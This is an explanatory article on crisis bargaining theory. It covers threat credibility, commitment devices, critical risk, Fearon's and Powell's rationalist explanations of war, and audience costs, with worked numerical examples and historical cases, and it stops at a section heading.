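# Crisis bargaining: what makes threats credible, and how to keep them from being carried out

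## Threats, promises and what makes a threat credible

Crisis bargaining is negotiation in which one side demands something and threatens to harm the other if it refuses. A government may threaten war over a border, a union may threaten a strike over wages, and a company may threaten a price war. Carrying out the threat would usually hurt both sides, since even the winner of a war loses lives and money, and strikers lose their pay. In this literature, a threat is a declared intention to harm another party unless it does, or refrains from, a stated act. A promise is a pledge to provide a benefit. A threat is credible if the target thinks the chance of its being carried out after a refusal is high enough to matter. Economists and political scientists built the theory largely during the Cold War, and its central question is why anyone should believe a threat when carrying it out would leave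 the threatener worse off.

Some threats are easy to believe. The United States does not have to persuade anyone that its troops would defend California, as the economist Thomas Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, but some in France doubted that it would launch missiles to defend them. Schelling had drawn the underlying distinction in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), where he wrote that a country that says it will fight if attacked is only reporting its incentives. The harder case is a threat to do something that the threatener has no reason to do, before the event or after it, except that the prospect may frighten the other side.

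For a long time, NATO's declared policy was massive retaliation, which meant answering a Soviet move into Western Europe with nuclear strikes on the Soviet homeland. Announcing this policy served American interests, but carrying it out would have brought nuclear war to the United States. Slantchev (2005), in *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment*, calls this a dynamic commitment problem, in which a state benefits from committing to an act that it will later have no interest in carrying out.

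Schelling reprinted the essay in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), which most later work builds on. He shared the 2005 Nobel Memorial Prize in Economic Sciences with the game theorist Robert Aumann.

### The crisis game

The simplest model has two players and three moves. The threatener makes a demand backed by a threat. The target then complies or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat or backs down. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, uses the same choices to analyse both blackmail and deterrence. *Factors of extortion scenarios* breaks extortion into the same steps.

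Suppose the target holds something worth 100 to it, and the threatener demands a part worth 40. The payoffs are as follows.

| Outcome | Target gets | Threatener gets |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | 60 | 40 |
| Target refuses, threatener backs down | 100 | 0 |
| Target refuses, threatener carries out the threat | −100 | −50 |

A threatener that never makes the demand also gets 0. Later sections return to these numbers as the punishment example.

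Game theorists solve such a game by starting at the last move and working back. After a refusal, the threatener gets −50 for carrying out the threat and 0 for backing down, so it backs down. The target can predict this, so it compares 60 for complying with 100 for refusing, and refuses. The threat fails even though both sides know the punishment would be terrible for the target.

The order of moves matters here, and Nash equilibrium alone doesn't account for it. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. The pair "punish any refusal" and "comply" is a Nash equilibrium. A target that expected certain punishment would lose by refusing, and the threatener has no reason to change its plan because it receives its 40 without having to punish. But the threatener would not choose to punish if the target did refuse.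 Subgame perfection, a stricter test that the economist Reinhard Selten introduced in the 1960s, rules out such plans. It requires the players' strategies to be an equilibrium in every part of the game that starts from some later position, including positions that the players never expect to reach. After a refusal, the threatener can either punish, for a payoff of −50, or back down, for a payoff of 0, so its strategy must be to back down.

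In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) gives Schelling much of the credit for this change in the theory. Game theorists of the 1950s usually reduced a game to a single stage, in which all players chose complete plans at once, or to a list of what each coalition could secure for itself. Both simplifications hide timing, which Schelling's examples of threats depended on.

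The same reasoning shows how a threatener could make its threat credible. Suppose that, before making the demand, it could visibly remove its option to back down. The target would then have to choose between complying, for a payoff of 60, and refusing, for −100. It would comply, so having fewer options would get the threatener 40 instead of nothing. A commitment device is anything that makes a threat or promise hold by removing a later choice or attaching a penalty to it.

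Schelling's example was a buyer who values a house at $20,000. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for it. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would rather walk away, and a seller who understands this should take the $16,000. Schelling noted that the bet works only if the seller knows about it and cannot find the third party and buy the buyer's release.

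Promises, like threats, can be hard to believe because the person making them may not want to follow through when the time comes. Slantchev (2014) points out in *National Security Strategy* that a threat burdens its maker when it fails, while a promise does so when it succeeds. For example, a kidnapper who has collected the ransom may have no reason left to release the hostage.

### Resolve, types and the critical risk

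The threat in the example was empty because the target knew that carrying it out would leave the threatener 50 worse off. In a real crisis the target seldom knows this. Usually only a side itself knows its resolve, meaning how willing it is to fight or accept losses rather than concede. The economist John Harsanyi introduced the standard way to model this uncertainty in 1967–68. Each player could be one of several versions, called types, and the other side knows only how likely each type is.

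Let an unresolved threatener have the payoffs above, and let a resolved one get +10 from carrying out the threat, perhaps because it cares a great deal about its reputation. The resolved type will punish a refusal and the unresolved type will not. The target then has to decide how likely punishment must be before it should give in. If *p* is the probability of punishment, refusing is worth on average

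100 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 100 − 200*p*.

Complying is worth 60, so complying and refusing are equally good for the target when the probability of punishment is *p* = (100 − 60) / (100 + 100) = 20%. The target does better to comply if the probability is higher and to refuse if it is lower. This threshold is called the critical risk. In general, it equals what the target gives up by complying, divided by the difference in value between refusing without punishment and refusing with it.

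The term "critical risk" comes from Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, who derived the measure for a different decision. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) considered a Soviet government that had some fear of an American first strike and had to choose between launching a nuclear attack and waiting. Waiting was a gamble because it could end in peace or in an American strike, while the outcome of attacking was more certain. The Soviet critical risk was the probability of an American strike at which Moscow would be indifferent between attacking and waiting.

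Washington had reason to want the Soviet critical risk to be high, so that no ambiguous radar signal could make an attack look sensible. Ellsberg used the concept to criticise a plan to place vulnerable, fixed missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy the missiles on the ground, so they would hardly reduce what it could gain by attacking first, but they would make an American first strike much worse for it. They would therefore lower the Soviet critical risk and make an attack more tempting. In the punishment example, by contrast, the threatener gains from a low critical risk. In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD*, Powell (1987) later gave both resolve and critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a crisis between two nuclear powers as a sequence of moves under incomplete information.

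Only the target's payoffs enter the calculation, so a threat can work without hurting the target more than it hurts the threatener, contrary to a common belief. Schelling remarked that the driver of a new car could successfully threaten to smash into an old one. The threatener's own losses matter only indirectly, because they affect how likely the target thinks it is that the threat is real.

Bluffing can still work under the 20% threshold. In this game, making a threat carries no penalty and an unresolved threatener loses nothing by backing down, so both resolved and unresolved threateners will make the demand. The target therefore can't use the demand to tell which type it faces. If one threatener in ten is resolved, the target puts the risk at 10% and refuses everyone. If three in ten are resolved, it complies with everyone, including bluffers. In the first case, a resolved threatener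 is refused even though its threat is sincere and would work if the target could recognise it.

### When a threat is worth making

Commitment looks like a cure, but it exposes the threatener to a loss that a bluffer avoids. Take a threatener with the original payoffs that has bound itself completely and will certainly punish a refusal. If *q* is the chance that the target complies, making the threat is worth

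40*q* − 50 × (1 − *q*) = 90*q* − 50.

Keeping quiet is worth 0. The threat pays only if *q* is greater than 5/9, or about 56%.

A target that knew of the commitment and had the payoffs in the table would certainly comply, so the condition would be easy to meet. Compliance is uncertain because the message may not arrive, the target may not believe it, or the target may already have committed itself to refusing. The target may also value the stake more than the threatener thinks. A government that expects to be overthrown if it gives way might rate compliance at −120, and it would then refuse even if punishment were certain. A threatener that meets such targets more than four times in nine loses on average by committing itself, however strong the commitment.

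Making the punishment larger does not remove the problem. Schelling held that a deterrent threat cannot be too large as long as it is still believable, because a threat that works is never carried out. But when a threat can fail, a larger punishment also has a downside for the threatener. If a harsher punishment leaves the target with −300, the critical risk falls from 20% to 10%. If carrying out that punishment means a loss of 150 for the threatener, the threat is now worth making only if the chance of compliance is at least 79%.

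### Deterrent and compellent threats

A deterrent threat is meant to stop the target from doing something it has not yet done, while a compellent threat is meant to make it change what it is doing or give something up. Schelling coined the word "compellence" in *The Art of Commitment* because English had no convenient opposite for deterrence. The crisis game covers both kinds of threat, but the practical demands on the threatener differ.

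Deterrence mostly means arranging the situation and waiting. A driver who parks across a road threatens a collision without doing anything more, and whoever comes along decides whether to collide. A driver who wants to force a parked car out of the way has to drive at it so fast that only the other driver can prevent the crash. In compellence, the threatener has to act first, and often has to start the punishment and continue it until the target gives in. The punishment must therefore be one the threatener can bear to keep up for that long. In June 1945, French troops were occupying part of northern Italy against Allied wishes. President Truman stopped issuing supplies to the French army until it withdrew, which put steady pressure on Paris without giving it an attack to respond to.

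A compellent demand also needs a deadline. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a target told to act can simply delay if it has no deadline. The deadline must allow enough time to comply, but not so much that the target has no need to. Slantchev criticises Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the United Nations during the Cuban missile crisis, for declaring that he would wait for a Soviet answer until hell froze over, when the Soviet Union needed only to wait until its missiles were ready.

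A characteristic weakness of deterrent threats is that the target can use what Schelling calls salami tactics, advancing in steps so small that none seems worth the threatened response. The threatener discovers too late that it has lost what it meant to protect.

Both sorts of threat depend on a promise not to harm the target if it complies, and a threat may fail because the target believes the threat but not the promise. Schelling wrote in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence*, that pain has to appear to depend on the victim's behaviour. A sentry who says "one more step and I shoot" is understood to mean that stopping is safe, and each day without a shot confirms it. A target told to "move back a mile" has no such proof, because the next demand may be for a second mile. In the punishment example, if the target expects that giving up 40 now will lead to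 another demand for 40, which it will also have to meet, compliance is worth 20 to it instead of 60, and the critical risk doubles to 40%.

### Four answers to the credibility question

Ellsberg's lecture listed several ways to make a threat plausible even when carrying it out would hurt the threatener. The threatener could bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what would be rational, or be irrational, as Hitler was, or merely seem so. The later literature has settled into four main accounts, which partly overlap with his list.

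On one account, a threatener should bind itself in advance by making it impossible to back down or by attaching a penalty to doing so. In the punishment example, any penalty above 50 would be enough, because carrying out the threat would then be the smaller loss. Public threats may work this way if they create audience costs, the penalties a leader faces at home or abroad for backing down.

Another way to make a threat credible is to spend money before the fight, for instance by mobilising an army. The threatener cannot recover the money whatever happens next, so spending it need not change the final choice between punishing and backing down. The spending persuades the target only if a threatener unwilling to carry out the threat would have found it too expensive.

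Brinkmanship is coercion through a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls. It rests on the idea that the disaster could happen without anyone choosing it. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025) models a dispute between two states over something that neither would deliberately launch a nuclear first strike to keep from the other. They might still fight a conventional war over it, which could turn nuclear.

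The remaining account gives much less weight to technique. It holds that targets look at the threatener's interests and power, and perhaps its record, and believe threats that it would have reason to carry out anyway. A threatener can then avoid committing itself in advance. Reputation complicates this account, because a side may accept a loss of 50 today to make its later threats believable, as Schelling noted in the 1956 essay.

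These accounts disagree about what a target learns from a show of firmness. A binding act can make even a half-hearted threatener likely to follow through, because it changes what that threatener will want to do later. Money spent in advance can only reveal resolve that already existed, unless it also makes fighting easier. If credibility depends on interests and power, neither should make a threat much more credible.

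Accounts of credibility also differ on what happens when the target refuses. A fully bound threatener has to carry out the threat and accept the loss. One that has paid in advance can still retreat, but it does not get its money back. In brinkmanship, the outcome depends partly on luck. A threatener that is not bound can drop the demand, which is also why a target may doubt the threat.

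## Why rational sides end up fighting

In the crisis game, the demand was fixed at 40. Real opponents can usually choose how much to demand and offer, which makes fighting harder to explain. War leaves the two sides with less to share, so both could do better by agreeing in advance to roughly the division it would produce. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what prevents such agreements, and much of the later formal work on war starts from his answer.

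### The bargaining range

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, which must divide a good worth 1, such as a stretch of territory. A's share is *x* and B's is 1 − *x*. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability *p*, and the war costs A an amount *c*_A and B an amount *c*_B. On average, war is worth *p* − *c*_A to A and 1 − *p* − *c*_B to B.

A therefore prefers any share above *p* − *c*_A to war, and B prefers peace as long as A's share stays below *p* + *c*_B. The divisions between these limits form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Its width is *c*_A + *c*_B, the total cost of the war, so a costlier war leaves more room for agreement.

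Fearon gives the example of two people dividing $100. They can fight for the money, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning it all. Fighting is worth $30 on average to each person, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

In the model, the cost of war is relative to the stakes, so a state that cares little about the territory has a high cost even if it expects few casualties. A state that cares a great deal about the territory has a low cost, which is what high resolve means in these models.

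The result needs only a few assumptions. The sides must recognise that there is one true probability of victory, even if they don't know it. They must not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and the good must be divisible. Under these assumptions, even a state that expects to gain a great deal from war compared with the present situation would accept some concession instead of fighting.

Fearon used this result against several familiar explanations of war. One is anarchy, the absence of a world government that could stop states from fighting. Anarchy explains why states can go to war, but not why they choose to when a less destructive way to settle the dispute exists. Another explanation is that both sides expected to gain more from war than they would lose. This is also not enough, because a settlement could have given each of them more than war would.

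Two explanations survived his criticism. The sides may have private information that they have reason to misstate, or they may face a commitment problem, in which a deal would benefit both but one could not be trusted to keep it. Researchers have since tested both explanations in laboratory games, which a later section describes.

### The risk-return trade-off

Suppose A makes one take-it-or-leave-it demand, and B either accepts it or fights. If A knew B's cost of war, it would demand *p* + *c*_B, the most B would give up to avoid fighting, and there would be no war. But A usually does not know how much B cares about the issue. Let *p* be 0.5 and A's cost be 0.1, and suppose A thinks B's cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 0.4.

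B fights if its cost is below *x* − 0.5, so the probability of war is (*x* − 0.5) / 0.4. War is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to A. The table shows what different demands are worth to A on average.

| A's demand | Chance of war | A's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.60 | 25% | 0.550 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.70 | 50% | 0.550 |
| 0.80 | 75% | 0.500 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

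A's best demand is 0.65, which leads to war 37.5% of the time. A could get 0.5 with no risk of war, but demanding 0.65 gives it more on average. This is the risk-return trade-off, in which a larger demand gives A more if B accepts but makes B less likely to accept. Raising the demand from 0.65 to 0.66 would give A another 0.01 in the 62.5% of cases in which B accepts. It would also raise the chance of war by 2.5 percentage points, and war is worth 0.25 less to A than the settlement. The gain and the loss are both 0.00625, so A has no reason to ask for more.

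A demands less when its own cost of war is higher. With a cost of 0.2, its best demand is 0.60 and the chance of war falls to 25%. With a cost of 0.4 or more, A demands only 0.5 and B never fights.

In every war in this example, both sides would have preferred some settlement to fighting. If B's cost was 0.1, for instance, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 would have left both better off. A demanded 0.65 because it was betting that B's cost was higher.

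Uncertainty about strength can also lead to fighting. If both people in the $100 example are sure they would win, each values the fight at $80, and no split can satisfy them both. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that wars usually begin with a disagreement about relative strength. The worked example shows that war can also begin without one, since A and B agree that each has an even chance of winning.

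### Why the sides do not simply tell each other

Secrets alone can't explain war, because sharing them would reveal settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. If A knew that B's cost was 0.1, it would demand 0.6 instead of 0.65, and there would be no war. A would get 0.6 instead of 0.4 from fighting, and B would be no worse off. But B would also claim a cost of 0.1 if its true cost were 0.35, to get a smaller demand. A therefore learns nothing useful from the claim and ignores it. Fearon proved that letting B make a costless announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war, as long as A does not choose its demand at random.

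The proof applies to a game in which A makes one demand and takes the whole benefit of avoiding war. Trager (2013), in *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve*, analysed a similar model in which both sides share that benefit. There, a state that makes a higher demand can convince its opponent that it is more willing to fight for a good outcome, even though making the demand carries no penalty in itself. How much information such statements convey therefore depends on how the two sides bargain.

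Fearon's main historical example is the crisis of July 1914, in which Germany backed Austria's plan to crush Serbia. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, concealed how strongly he supported Austria so that Germany would not look like the aggressor, and for the same reason avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. The British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it was harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

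States also have reasons to hide their strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. It might have won concessions by convincing Russia of this, but Russia had no reason to take Japan's word, and revealing the Japanese plan of attack would have made it less likely to work.

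The evidence for private information is stronger for resolve than for power. If secret military strength often mattered, leaders should sometimes conclude from an opponent's firmness that the opponent is stronger than they had thought. Fearon knew of no clear case of this in any crisis, though leaders often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. He suggested that many disagreements about power may arise because war is hard to predict, so analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions.

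Private information also does little to explain why one crisis ends in war and another does not, because states always have secrets and reasons to exaggerate. Gartzke (1999) argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. In the worked example, A behaves the same way whether or not war follows. The outcome depends on B's cost, which an outside observer is unlikely to know any better than A does.

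### When power is about to shift

A second weakness of the account is that secrets should matter less as a war goes on. Powell pointed out in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that 70 of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually know each other's abilities and resolve well. In the standard models, a state that knew exactly what its opponent would settle for would always offer it. But in 1939, Britain's leaders became less willing to give Hitler what he wanted as they became more certain of what it was.

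Commitment problems can cause war even when neither side has any secrets. Suppose the good is worth 1 in each of two periods, and a war now would settle who holds it in both. B would win with probability 0.7 now but only 0.2 in the second period, because A is growing stronger. War costs each side 0.1. By fighting now, B gets on average

0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3,

and A gets 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5. Two periods of peace are worth 2 in total, so the sides could share an extra 0.2 by avoiding war. If B kept 0.7 of the good in both periods, for instance, it would get 1.4 and A would get 0.6.

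But A would have no reason to honour this deal in the second period. War would then be worth only 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to B, so A could demand 0.9 and B would give in. Even if A gave B the whole good in the first period, peace would be worth at most 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 to B. B therefore attacks while it is still strong. The war leaves both sides worse off than the deal would have, and A would commit to smaller demands if it could.

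A preventive war is one that a declining state starts to avoid bargaining later from a weaker position. Fearon argued that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept, although preventive war is often attributed to fear of a later attack. German leaders before 1914 worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but nobody could have enforced the promise. Fear of a stronger Russia made Germany more willing to risk war, but Fearon did not think it caused the war by itself, because Germany seems at first to have hoped that Russia would accept the attack on Serbia.

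A rising state can sometimes solve the problem by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon interpreted the old European practice of compensation this way. A state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make matching gains, which gave them less reason to attack.

### Powell's general condition

Fearon described several kinds of commitment problem, and Powell showed that they share the same mechanism. Two sides share a stream of benefits but cannot commit to how they will divide it in the future. Either can use force to secure a share, but force destroys some of the benefits. A side that is weak now and expects to become stronger has to offer its opponent enough in the meantime to keep it from fighting. The most it can offer is everything available today, plus whatever part of the future benefits it could not later take back by force. If its opponent could secure more than this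 by fighting now, it goes to war.

War occurs if the amount the rising side can secure by force grows from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is the total minus what the two sides could each secure by fighting now. Shifts in power therefore cause war only when they are both large and rapid.

The two-period example lies exactly on the border of Powell's condition. A can secure 0.5 by fighting now and 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 by fighting in the second period, an increase of 0.2. The surplus is also 0.2 (2 − 1.3 − 0.5). Powell's condition assumes that A makes the most generous promise it could be trusted to keep, which is to take 0.7 in the second period and leave B with 0.3. Peace would then be worth 1.3 to B, the same as war. The earlier calculation gave 1.1 because it assumed that A would set the later terms. If B's later chance of winning were 0.1 instead of 0.2, B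 would prefer to fight no matter who set the later terms.

Powell's condition also covers the advantage of striking first. Fearon compared this problem to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone. In Powell's terms, a side that chooses to talk gives up the first strike and so shifts power to its opponent. Suppose that two equal sides face a war that would destroy a fifth of the disputed good, and that whoever attacks first wins 70% of the time. Attacking first is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of the good to either side, so no division can give both sides enough to keep them at peace.

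Fearon doubted that a first-strike advantage often causes war by itself. European leaders in 1914 thought it very important to attack first, but their countries had held the same weapons and stayed at peace until that summer. He thought it more likely that a first-strike advantage narrows the range of workable settlements, which makes other problems more dangerous.

The disputed good may also be a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns expected him to use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed. Later work by Fearon, which Powell describes, found that this problem leads to war in fewer cases than it seems to. If each concession shifts power only a little, the weaker side does best to keep conceding, and there is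 no war. Salami tactics can therefore succeed even when the target foresees every demand. War requires a sudden jump in power, such as when a mountain pass changes hands. Powell calculated that if war destroys a fifth of the good, control of the pass must raise a side's chance of winning by at least 25 percentage points before war can result.

Powell's article gives two further causes of war that do not involve a growing rival. A ruling faction may choose war if victory would help it stay in power, because it cannot trust its domestic opponents to share the gains from peace. A state may also attack because deterring its enemy for ever would cost more than trying to eliminate it. In a 1953 letter to his secretary of state, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of holding off the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

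### Goods that cannot be divided

Some disputes seem to allow no compromise. Only one prince could take the Spanish throne in 1870, and the quarrel over it led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon accepted that an indivisible good could in theory leave no settlement that both sides prefer to war, but he thought this rare because states can usually pay each other or link the dispute to another issue. In 1898, President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid fighting over it.

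Powell went further and argued that even when a good really cannot be divided, the sides fight over it because of a commitment problem. War over such a good is a lottery that destroys some of what the sides are fighting for, and they could hold the same lottery without the destruction. Suppose two equally strong states want the same holy site, and war would destroy a fifth of its value. Fighting is worth 0.4 of the site's value to each state, while tossing a coin for it is worth 0.5, so both should prefer the coin. But the loser of the toss gets nothing, and could still expect 0.4 from fighting. The states avoid war only if each can bind itself to accept the result, just as arbitration saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court afterwards.

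### Results that hold for any bargaining procedure

The 37.5% risk of war came from a game in which A makes one demand and B must accept it or fight. Real crises have no fixed rules, and different rules can change the result. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, pointed out that states often reach peaceful agreements after several offers and counteroffers, while in many models the first offer leads either to agreement or to war. In their model, the sides can settle peacefully despite private information, as long as the dissatisfied state is not too impatient.

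Banks (1990), in *Equilibrium Behavior in Crisis Bargaining Games*, showed that some results hold under any bargaining procedure. When only one side has private information about what it would gain from war, the more that side expects to gain, the better it does in a peaceful settlement and the more likely war becomes.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), extended this approach to cases in which both sides have private information. They used the revelation principle, a theorem that a neutral referee could reproduce the outcome of any bargaining game by asking each side for its private information and applying a fixed rule under which neither side gains by lying. So if no such rule guarantees peace, no bargaining procedure can. Fey and Ramsay also required agreements to be voluntary, so that either side can reject a settlement that is worse for it than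 war.

They found that uncertainty about costs is the easier problem. In the worked example, an arbitrator could propose an even split. Every type of B would accept, because even a B with no war costs expects only 0.5 from fighting, and A would accept because it expects only 0.4. War broke out in the example because A could make the demand itself and preferred to gamble.

Fey and Ramsay proved, however, that resolve can improve a state's expected outcome only if there is some chance of war. If peace were guaranteed and claiming to be resolved brought a better settlement, unresolved states would make the claim too, because bluffing would carry no risk of war.

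Uncertainty about strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that A's chance of winning could be anything between 0.3 and 0.7, with all values equally likely, and only B knows the value. War costs each side 0.05. The strongest type of B would win 70% of the time, so it needs at least 0.65 to stay at peace. Every other type must then get the same on average, or it would pretend to be the strongest. A expects to win half the time, so it needs at least 0.45. These amounts add up to 1.1, but the prize is worth only 1, so every procedure leaves some risk of war. If war cost each side 0.1, they would need 0.6 and 0.4, and a procedure that always avoids war would just be possible. An outside power could also prevent war by adding the missing 0.1, though in other cases the subsidy might have to be nearly as large as the prize.

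Liu (2021), in *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining*, found a similar condition for crises in which leaders bargain on behalf of their citizens. Peace can be guaranteed only if the disputed good is large enough to give each side what its strongest type would expect from war. Leaders who personally escape some of the costs of war expect more from it and so are harder to satisfy.

### When neither a settlement nor a walkout is binding

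The take-it-or-leave-it game assumes that A keeps to its offer once B has accepted it, and that war follows if B refuses. Real states may lack these commitments. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) removes the two assumptions one at a time and then together.

Fey and colleagues found that letting A withdraw an accepted offer does not lead to larger demands, even though A learns from the acceptance that B is less resolved than it might have been. In the worked example, if B accepts 0.65, A learns that B's cost is at least 0.15. But A had already decided that asking these types for more than 0.65 was not worth the risk. They were the only types that mattered to that decision, because the others would have fought anyway, so B's acceptance gives A no reason to change it.

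The commitment to fight after a refusal matters more. If B turns down 0.65, A learns that B's cost of war is below 0.15. A would then rather offer an even split, worth 0.5 to A, than fight a war worth 0.4. If B expects this second offer, it has a reason to refuse the first, even if its cost of war is high. Fey and colleagues found that bargaining does change when A can keep negotiating instead of fighting, but the change is smaller when the two sides are more patient. When neither the settlement nor the walkout was binding, the sides behaved as they did when both were binding.

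States that deal with each other repeatedly may have another reason to fight a war that neither wants. In a model by Yared (2010), one country must make concessions to another, and war is the punishment for failing to make them. Both countries know that the war is wasteful when it comes, but the prospect of it gives the first country a reason to keep conceding.

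## The case for binding oneself in advance

A state that has made retreat impossible or too damaging does not have to prove how much it cares about the issue, because the target can see that resistance now means war. Even a state with little resolve can use this method, and it loses nothing by doing so if the target gives way.

### Schelling's devices

The simplest device is to destroy one's own line of retreat. Slantchev gives several examples in *Military Threats* (2011). In Mexico, Hernán Cortés had nine of his twelve ships run aground after some of his men talked of returning to Cuba. Before the Battle of Yashima in 1185, the Japanese commander Minamoto no Yoshitsune refused to fit his boats with reverse oars because they would make fleeing easier. By contrast, the Greek commander Xenophon wanted the enemy to think that retreat was easy in every direction, since soldiers with no way out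 may fight to the death.

These commanders were mainly binding their own men. Governments in a crisis seem much less willing to bind themselves. Slantchev cites the political scientists Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing, who expected to find many such commitments in their study of historical crises but found no unambiguous case. Leaders usually want to keep the final decision on war open, since the target may misread a commitment or fail to notice it.

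Tripwire troops leave a government more choice. Schelling's example was the American garrison in West Berlin, which was far too small to stop a Soviet attack. But its soldiers would die in one, and Washington could hardly stay out of the war after that. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO placed about 40,000 troops under its command in the eastern part of the alliance (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, 2026). Such deployments also cost money whether or not anyone attacks, so they combine binding with paying in advance.

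A government can also delegate the decision to someone who is not free to give way. Schelling pointed out that American negotiators are in a stronger position if Congress has fixed their terms by law, because the other side knows the negotiators cannot offer more. A government could delegate the decision to a machine for the same reason.

Public pledges work by attaching a penalty to backing down. In Schelling's example, union officials persuade their members before wage talks that the company can afford $2 an hour, and that only an incompetent negotiator would settle for much less. The officials can still accept $1.60, but they may lose their jobs if they do.

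### How an audience cost changes the decision

The same reasoning applies to a leader who makes a public threat. Suppose a state demands a province and threatens to fight for it. Fighting is certain to win the province but reduces the state's payoff by 50, while dropping the demand leaves the state with 0. A state that values the province at 90 gains 40 by fighting. One that values it at 40 would lose 10, so it would rather back down.

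Now suppose the leader has promised the public that the province will be theirs, and would suffer an audience cost of 20 for retreating. The unresolved state would lose 10 by fighting and 20 by backing down, so it fights. Any audience cost above 10 has this effect. If the state had only a 70% chance of winning, fighting would be worth 0.7 × 40 − 50 = −22, and the audience cost would have to be above 22 to make it fight.

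The state gets the province and incurs no penalty if the target yields, because the penalty applies only to backing down. If the target resists, they fight a war that would not otherwise have happened, an outcome called lock-in. Trager (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, estimated that audience costs can be large enough to make American presidents prefer wars they will not win.

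It is not obvious why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding a war. Retreat may offend their sense of national honour, suggest that the leader is incompetent or damage the country's credibility abroad. Citizens may also want a leader who can use the prospect of punishment to get better terms. Slantchev objects that the credibility argument assumes citizens care more about the country's reputation than their leader does. In a separate model of how citizens learn whether a policy is good, Slantchev found that leaders of democracies can create audience costs only with the help of media that are legally protected from political manipulation.

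In 1494, Piero de' Medici, the ruler of Florence, refused to let the French army march through Tuscany, then went secretly to the French king and conceded everything. The Florentines banished the Medici family and plundered its property, but then submitted to the king anyway. They seem to have punished Piero for the retreat itself, but the case is unclear because some influential citizens had opposed his defiance from the start.

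### Escalation as a war of attrition

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, built these penalties into a model of a crisis as a war of attrition, in which each side hopes to outlast the other. At every moment, each leader can attack, back down or escalate, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues.

Suppose the penalty for leaving grows by 2 a day for both sides, and an unresolved state on either side values war at −10. At the start, an unresolved state can leave without penalty. By staying a day, it risks losing 2 for the chance to gain the province, worth 40, if its rival leaves first. Staying is therefore worthwhile if the rival has at least about a 5% chance of leaving that day. Some unresolved states leave early and resolved ones do not, so each side becomes more convinced of the other's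 resolve the longer the crisis lasts.

After the fifth day, the penalty exceeds 10 and even an unresolved state would rather fight than retreat. If both sides are still in the crisis at that point, neither will back down, and war follows even if neither would have chosen it at the start.

A leader whose audience costs rise faster has an advantage. Suppose one side's penalty for backing down grows by 5 a day and its rival's by 2. After two days the first side is committed, while the rival's penalty is only 4, so an unresolved rival does better to back down. Fearon found that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down, and that the visible balance of power and interests has no direct effect on who does so once the crisis has begun. He thought that voters could punish leaders more easily than the subjects of autocracies could, and that democracies might therefore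 signal their intentions more clearly. This might help explain why democracies have almost never fought each other.

The border dispute between India and China shows how public commitments can trap a leader. In 1959, Prime Minister Nehru had to disclose his correspondence with China to Parliament. He presented the Chinese presence as an intrusion into Indian territory and repeatedly gave assurances that the army was ready to expel it. Slantchev argues that Nehru knew India could not win such a fight, but by late that year he had in effect committed himself not to negotiate over the territory. When he invited the Chinese premier to talks in 1960, he had to insist that they were not negotiations. Nehru's commitment was believable, but it eventually led China to give up hope of a settlement and attack in October 1962 instead of backing down.

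### Why tying hands pays more and risks more

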